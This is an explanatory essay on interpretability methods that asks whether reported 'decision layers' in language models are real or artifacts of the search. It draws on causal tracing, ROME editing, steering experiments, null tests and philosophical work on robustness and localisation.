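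Claude's weights seem to favour this format. Within the band, feed-forward blocks amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Gurnee and colleagues also identified the 1% of the band's attention heads that best carry J-space contents from one token to another. When they disabled these heads, Claude could report a concept they had inserted into its states in only 9% of trials, down from 54%. At the most affected layers, 67% of the J-lens's top 25 words remained, compared with 86% when they disabled random heads. Most predictions don't depend on these heads, though. Disabling them changed Claude's most likely next token at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% for random heads.

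The J-space also doesn't correspond to a particular set of components. Dehaene and Naccache point out that global workspace theory predicts dedicated neurons with long-range connections, while the J-space consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else. It comes closest to being a bottleneck for the intermediate steps of silent reasoning, but only if its contents are counted at every token position and across many layers. Holding the J-space fixed in so many places makes the bottleneck test easier to pass, but not trivial, because the J-space is a small part of each state. A stricter test would hold it fixed at a single layer or token and measure how much of the change still gets past it.

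Most of these results come from Claude models, whose weights aren't public. Anthropic has released code for applying the J-lens to open models, and Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, has independently replicated some of the findings on one. His replication appears in the invited comments, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether much smaller models have a comparable workspace. Most of the models in which other researchers have looked for decision layers and circuits are in this smaller range.

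## What would show that the place is real and not a product of the search?

Most methods for finding where a model decides its answer return a location even if the network has no single place where it decides. A curve plotted across layers always has a steepest point, and a circuit search nearly always returns some circuit. The philosopher William Wimsatt proposed a general criterion in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). He calls a feature robust if we can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways, which gives us reason to call it real. A flaw in a microscope's lens might produce a false spot in the image of a cell, but a second instrument that works on a different principle is unlikely to show the same spot.

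A claim that a model decides at layer 15 would be much stronger if several methods with different weaknesses all gave the same layer.

### What counts as agreement

Wimsatt warned that agreement between methods means little if they share a source of error. Two methods that use the model's output matrix can fail at the same layers for the same reason. If researchers steer along the direction they found with their probe, any flaw in the prompts used to find it affects both results.

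Rough agreement is also easy to get by chance. If two methods each picked one of 32 layers at random, they would land within three layers of each other about 21% of the time. If both picked from the middle 16 layers, the chance would rise to 39%. Researchers therefore need to say in advance how close the results must be to count as agreement, and repeat the comparison on many models.

Even if the locus is real, different methods can point to different layers. Suppose a model given a prompt about the Colosseum chooses Italy over Spain at layer 15 of the final position. A probe for the subject would succeed much earlier. The logit lens might succeed a few layers later, once the choice is in the output format. Replacing the state at "Colosseum" would change the answer if done below layer 15 but not above it. Replacing the final-position state with one from a prompt about Spain would start to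 change the answer to Spain at layer 15. A good hypothesis about a locus predicts a separate result for each method, and the evidence is strong if all the predictions hold.

### Three readouts of one choice

In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) tested a 24-layer Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters on questions that each came with two documents supporting different answers. For example, one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989. The model usually answered from one document without mentioning the conflict.

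On 30 questions, Assefa and Cho measured when three signals of the coming choice first appeared. The median onset was layer 4.5 for the logit-lens margin between the first tokens of the two answers, layer 11 for the activity of selected feed-forward neurons, and layer 15 for a measure that uses only attention. These onsets span 44% of the network. Assefa and Cho infer that the neurons reflect a commitment that comes after the model first prefers one token.

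That sequence is plausible, but each onset also depends on how the method works. With only two candidates, a meaningless early reading matches the eventual answer half the time, so the onset of 4.5 could be partly luck. The onset of 11 may follow from the choice of neurons. Assefa and Cho selected about 156 neurons that predict which document the model will use, and most of them are in layers 11 to 14.

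The few selected neurons in layer 3 were better predictors than those in layers 11 and 12. Assefa and Cho measured how far each layer's selected neurons pushed the state along a direction that separates the two choices. If we take one answer from each document at random, this measure ranks the two correctly 92% of the time for layer 3, 76% for layer 11 and 83% for layer 12. By this measure, a strong signal exists eight layers before the reported onset.

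Assefa and Cho also steered the model along that direction at layer 13. Normally, 51.5% of its answers came from the second document. Steering one way raised this to 74.7% and steering the other way lowered it to 32.2%, while steering along random directions left it between 51% and 52.3%. So the state at layer 13 affects the choice. But they steered towards a document only at that layer, and without the same test at other layers we can't tell whether layer 13 is special.

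### Steering where the lens reads nothing

Readout and control can also give conflicting results. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studies function vectors, which carry a task such as naming a country's capital. To make one, Nadaf took the average state on prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average state on prompts without them. Adding the vector to a state can make a model do the task without examples.

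Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models, for a total of 72 combinations. Steering counted as successful if it produced the right answer more than 10% of the time, and the logit lens if the answer was among its top ten tokens more than 10% of the time at its best layer. In ten combinations steering succeeded and the lens failed, while the reverse happened in three. In the most striking case, capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, adding the steering vector at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time, but the lens found it in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer, including the last, layer 32.

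Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode instructions for a computation, not answers. If so, a model that responds to steering at layer 4 may still select the capital many layers later. An intervention can start the process that leads to a choice without acting where the model makes it.

However, the comparison exaggerates the conflict. The lens readings came from runs without the vector, so they couldn't show an answer that the vector produced. At the last layer, the lens shows the unsteered model's own output, and even there the capital was rarely among the ten most likely next tokens. The scoring was also uneven, because steering succeeded if the capital appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens was scored only on the first.

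Nadaf later applied the lens to steered runs too and still found the capital in at most 7.8% of cases. If those readings include the last layer, the capital was rarely the next token even when steering worked. The scoring would then explain much of the gap without a hidden pathway.

In one of the Mistral models, the two methods agreed much better. When Nadaf steered it to name the colours of objects, the lens's accuracy rose from 1.2% to 91.8%. Readout and control also began at about the same depth in Rana's experiments with answer centroids. So readout and control sometimes agree, and whether they do seems to depend on the model, the task and the scoring.

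### Does locating a fact show where to change it?

A locus would be more convincing if it predicted something researchers hadn't used to find it, such as where an intervention will work best. The best-known test of this kind concerns stored facts, and its history gives anyone looking for a decision locus reason to be cautious.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

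1. The first run is normal, and the researchers save every internal state.
2. In the second run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer, "Seattle".
3. In the third run, they keep the noise but restore one saved state, and measure how much of the answer's probability returns.

They did this for 1,000 facts in the largest GPT-2. The noise lowered the probability of the answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from feed-forward blocks in the middle layers. A second group of important states was in the late layers at the last token of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the output comes from there.

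Meng and colleagues then tested whether they could change a fact at the place they had found. They treated one weight matrix $W$ in a middle feed-forward block as a lookup table, in which a key vector for the subject retrieves a value vector with facts about it. Their editing method, ROME, makes the key $k_*$ retrieve a new value while disturbing other entries as little as possible:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

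Here $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and $\Lambda$ is proportional to the difference between the new value and the old one. Such an edit can make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard test, ROME inserted the new answer 99.8% of the time.

Meng and colleagues conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at one layer would be weak evidence that the model had originally stored the fact there.

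Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and edited each one at several layers. If tracing finds the right place, edits should work best at layers with large tracing effects. At layer 6, the layer ROME uses by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). Across all the layers they tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

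Tracing had little to predict because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so most of the variation was probably between the last layer and all the others. The result is therefore clearer evidence that a fact can be overridden at almost any layer than that tracing is wrong. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The layer then explained much less of the variation (58.5% on average), and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

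"Does Localization Inform Editing?" concludes that tracing finds states that carry information about a fact, while editing finds places where a change can override what the other layers contribute. A place that appears to decide the model's answer can likewise pass the control test because it is able to override a choice the model normally makes elsewhere.

### Later evidence on tracing

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up work confirmed Hase and colleagues' result in more models. It uses gradients to choose which layers to edit. Other studies question whether tracing gives a stable location. According to *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), many individual facts don't show the pattern that Meng and colleagues found on average. In the same paper, ROME's edits often failed to carry over to synonyms or to the same fact stated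 in reverse, which suggests that the edits change an association between particular words more than a piece of knowledge.

*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) shows how much the traced layer can depend on wording:

| Prompt | Answer | Traced layer |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
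| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |

For both landmarks, the "You can find" wording gives a layer four lower than the first wording does, though five prompts are too few to establish a pattern. If this difference held up, the traced layer would depend partly on where the subject appears in the sentence. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the traced layer in GPT-J varied with the form of the knowledge. Tracing pointed to layers 2 to 4 for a rule's formula or description, and to layers 13 to 15 for particular instances of the rule.

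There is also evidence that tracing can predict where edits will work. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits worked better at layers and word positions with stronger tracing effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In these models, causal tracing, a gradient-based method and removing feed-forward blocks gave closely matching locations. The correlation between tracing effects and editing success across layers was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream, where edits also worked well far outside the layers that all three methods had identified.

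In Dream, the location is fairly robust in Wimsatt's sense, but it doesn't predict which layers are best to edit. A location that fails this test may still be real, because the failure removes only one reason for believing in it.

Another method is used to find where training stored an ability in the weights. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a base model with a version trained to follow instructions. The researchers copied the weights of one component at a time from the trained version into the base model, and measured how far this moved the base model's internal state towards the direction associated with following instructions. Components in early layers seemed to carry much of the ability, attention heads in the middle layers gathered and passed on their signals, and later components turned the result into text. A head that only gathers signals can look decisive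 under activation patching, although the ability lies mostly in the weights of other components. Either that head or those components could reasonably be called the place of the ability.

### Tests with nothing to find

A null test repeats a search under conditions where it should fail. If the search still finds a place, then finding one under normal conditions is weak evidence that the place is real. Researchers have run several such tests, though rarely all of them on the same claim.

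To check whether states contain an answer that the logit lens misses, Nadaf trained small neural networks as probes. For each probe, Nadaf trained another on the same states with the answers shuffled among the inputs. On the task of naming an object's colour, the real probes had the right colour in their top ten 82% to 88% of the time. The shuffled probes did at least as well, at 88% to 99%. There are only a few common colours, so a probe can succeed by listing them and ignoring the object. Without this control, Nadaf would have concluded that the colour was readable in all six models. After this correction, the probes found the answer in five of the ten cases in which steering worked and the lens failed. Rana's centroids easily passed a similar test.

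In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) examined a well-known claim that 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a seven-billion-parameter model control whether it answers truthfully. Earlier researchers had picked these heads with probes and steered them with the average difference between truthful and untruthful answers. Steering these heads this way worked much better than steering random sets of 16.

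Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible change to each set of heads. The chosen heads now did about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but so did many of the random sets. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five were as effective as fine-tuning, though none of the five stood out under the probes. The chosen heads' earlier advantage came largely from the steering method, which used the same activation statistics as the probes.

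This experiment shows that success at a chosen place is weak evidence that the place is real unless researchers have tried equally hard elsewhere. It doesn't show that all heads contribute equally to truthfulness, because a trained change can create a route that the model never normally uses. Interventions that insert only states from the model's own runs are less likely to create such a route.

Assefa and Cho also compared their neurons with 100 random sets from the same layers. On average, the random sets predicted the chosen document at close to chance. Two of them did at least as well as the selected neurons, but none separated the two choices as widely.

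**Untrained networks.** A network with random weights can't have a learned decision locus, so it can serve as a control. Heap and colleagues used this control for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). High scores on such metrics therefore don't show that a feature reflects something the model learned. In the search for decision layers, Lioubashevski and colleagues tested the order in which top tokens settle and found much the same order in an untrained GPT-2.

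The same test on an untrained network would be especially useful for the jump at layer 25 of Qwen3-4B, because *The Hard Decision Layer* attributes the jump's position to the architecture. If that is right, an untrained network of the same design might also jump at layer 25, and the jump would then be poor evidence of a learned choice. If the untrained network didn't jump there, the architecture alone couldn't explain the position.

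The most direct test is to build a model in which the right location is known. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues did this for knowledge in *LACUNA* (2026). They point out that researchers can't simply use one localisation method to check another, because the two could agree and both be wrong.

Boglioni and colleagues took models with one and seven billion parameters and continued their training on ordinary text mixed with facts about 1,200 fictional people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, leaving out some parts of the network, such as the last two layers. When the model trained on a fact about someone, only the weights assigned to that person's group could change. They then applied methods meant to remove selected knowledge. These methods often stopped the models from giving the facts, but they changed the wrong weights, and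 the facts could be recovered. When the researchers restricted a simple removal method to the right weights, it worked well and the facts were much harder to recover.

Knowing the true location helped with removal, although tracing had given Hase and colleagues almost no help with erasing facts. Perhaps facts do have useful locations and tracing finds them badly. But storing a fact in scattered, randomly chosen weights is unusual, and the rest of the network still has to recognise the name and produce the answer.

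LACUNA plants knowledge in a model, but there seems to be no comparable test yet that plants a place where the model decides. One could train a small transformer that receives part of the question only at layer 8, so that it can't choose earlier. Right after that layer, all information about the answer would have to pass through a channel that can carry only one of four options, so the model couldn't choose later either. A second model would have no such channel and would spread the choice over many layers. Researchers could then apply the logit lens, patching and circuit searches to both models. If a method reported a single decision layer in the second model, that layer would be a product of the search.

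### Localisation as a first guess

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson studied how biologists and neuroscientists look for the parts responsible for an activity. They treat localisation as a heuristic that is often useful but fails in predictable ways. It works well when the parts of a system operate mostly independently. In an integrated system, what each part does depends heavily on the others, so assigning the whole activity to one part can be seriously misleading.

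In 1897, Eduard Buchner showed that juice pressed from yeast could turn sugar into alcohol without living cells, and he attributed this to a single substance he called zymase. Biochemists later found that fermentation is a series of reactions that involve many enzymes and depend on each other for shared molecules. Buchner was wrong about the single substance, but his guess was useful because it led researchers to look for chemical parts in the juice.

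Language models are integrated to some extent. Work on self-repair shows that later components respond when earlier ones change, but Csordás and colleagues found that late layers work fairly independently of each other. The heuristic could therefore work for some parts of the computation and fail for others. Bechtel and Richardson's argument leaves open whether a search for a decision locus can succeed, but it suggests that researchers who find a component with a large effect should look for the parts it works with before calling it the place where the model decides.

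### Must there be a moment of arrival?

In *Time and the Observer* (1992), Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne reject the idea that the brain has a place where everything comes together and becomes conscious, which they call the Cartesian Theater. Different parts of the brain detect colour, shape and movement at different times. Scientists may be able to locate each event precisely, but Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that there is no further event in which the finished result is presented to an observer inside the brain.

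They compare this to asking when the British Empire learned that its war with the United States was over. British representatives signed the peace treaty in December 1814, but British troops who hadn't heard about it fought at New Orleans two weeks later. We can establish when each official and each general found out, but none of those moments is when the Empire as a whole found out, and better records wouldn't reveal one.

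The argument is about consciousness, so it applies to language models only by analogy. One reply is that a transformer is much easier to study than a brain. Its layers run in a fixed order, and researchers can record every state exactly, repeat the run and change a single number. A transformer also has a final state that determines the next token, and a brain may have no equivalent.

Once we have specified what we want to measure, the record of a run gives a definite answer, so we don't need to rely on reports or uncertain timing. But the layers don't put every event in order. For example, the state at layer 20 of the fifth token can affect the ninth token only above layer 20, so it can't affect the ninth token's state at layer 10. Nor can that state affect the fifth token, because a later token can never affect an earlier one. Which of the two states comes first therefore makes no difference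 to the computation.

We also can't tell from a complete record which event to call the decision. In the Colosseum example, we know every contribution exactly, but the control, readout and stability tests each give a different layer. More data wouldn't remove this disagreement, because each test uses a different definition of the decision. The reply therefore doesn't refute this part of Dennett and Kinsbourne's argument.

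But they deny only that there must be a single moment of arrival for everything. They accept that particular detections happen at definite places and times. By the same reasoning, a model with no general moment of decision could still convert an option into a letter at one layer.

### Real, artifact or relative

The first of three positions on a reported decision locus is that it is real in a strong sense, so any sound method would find it. *The Hard Decision Layer* comes close to this position when it reports a fixed layer at which each model commits to an answer, though its evidence comes from the logit lens alone. To establish this position, researchers would need to show that methods with different weaknesses agree across different wordings and kinds of question.

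The second position is that the place is an artifact, which the search would have found even in a network with no such structure. Wang and Veitch defend something like this for one case, though they don't claim that every location is an artifact. They argue that successful edits are no evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads. Null tests are the best way to decide, and results so far differ from case to case. The order in which top tokens settle looks like an artifact, but Rana's onset doesn't, because moves of similar size failed just before it and began to work after it.

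The third position is that such a place is real, but only relative to a stated choice, contrast and method. Several papers support parts of this position, but none defends all of it. Hase and colleagues argue that tracing and editing answer different questions, which makes the location relative to the method. Chughtai and colleagues show that a component's importance depends on which rival answer is used for comparison. Assefa and Cho find that different choices have different locations. The model's choice of document was easiest to read at layer 13, while it was writing the answer. Whether it would mention the conflict was easiest to read at layer 17, before the answer began.

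A location can depend on the search method and still be real. If replacing a state at layer 15 changes the model's answer from "Italy" to "Spain" and replacing it at layer 14 doesn't, that difference is a fact about the network, even if another method gives a different layer.

The third position can excuse any disagreement, because one can always say that two methods tested different things. To avoid this, researchers have to state the choice, the contrast and the method in advance, along with a result that would prove them wrong. For example, they could predict that Llama-3.1-8B selects one country over another at the final token position between layers 14 and 16. The prediction would fail if changing the subject's state above layer 16 still changed the answer, or if a randomly chosen range of layers passed the same tests.
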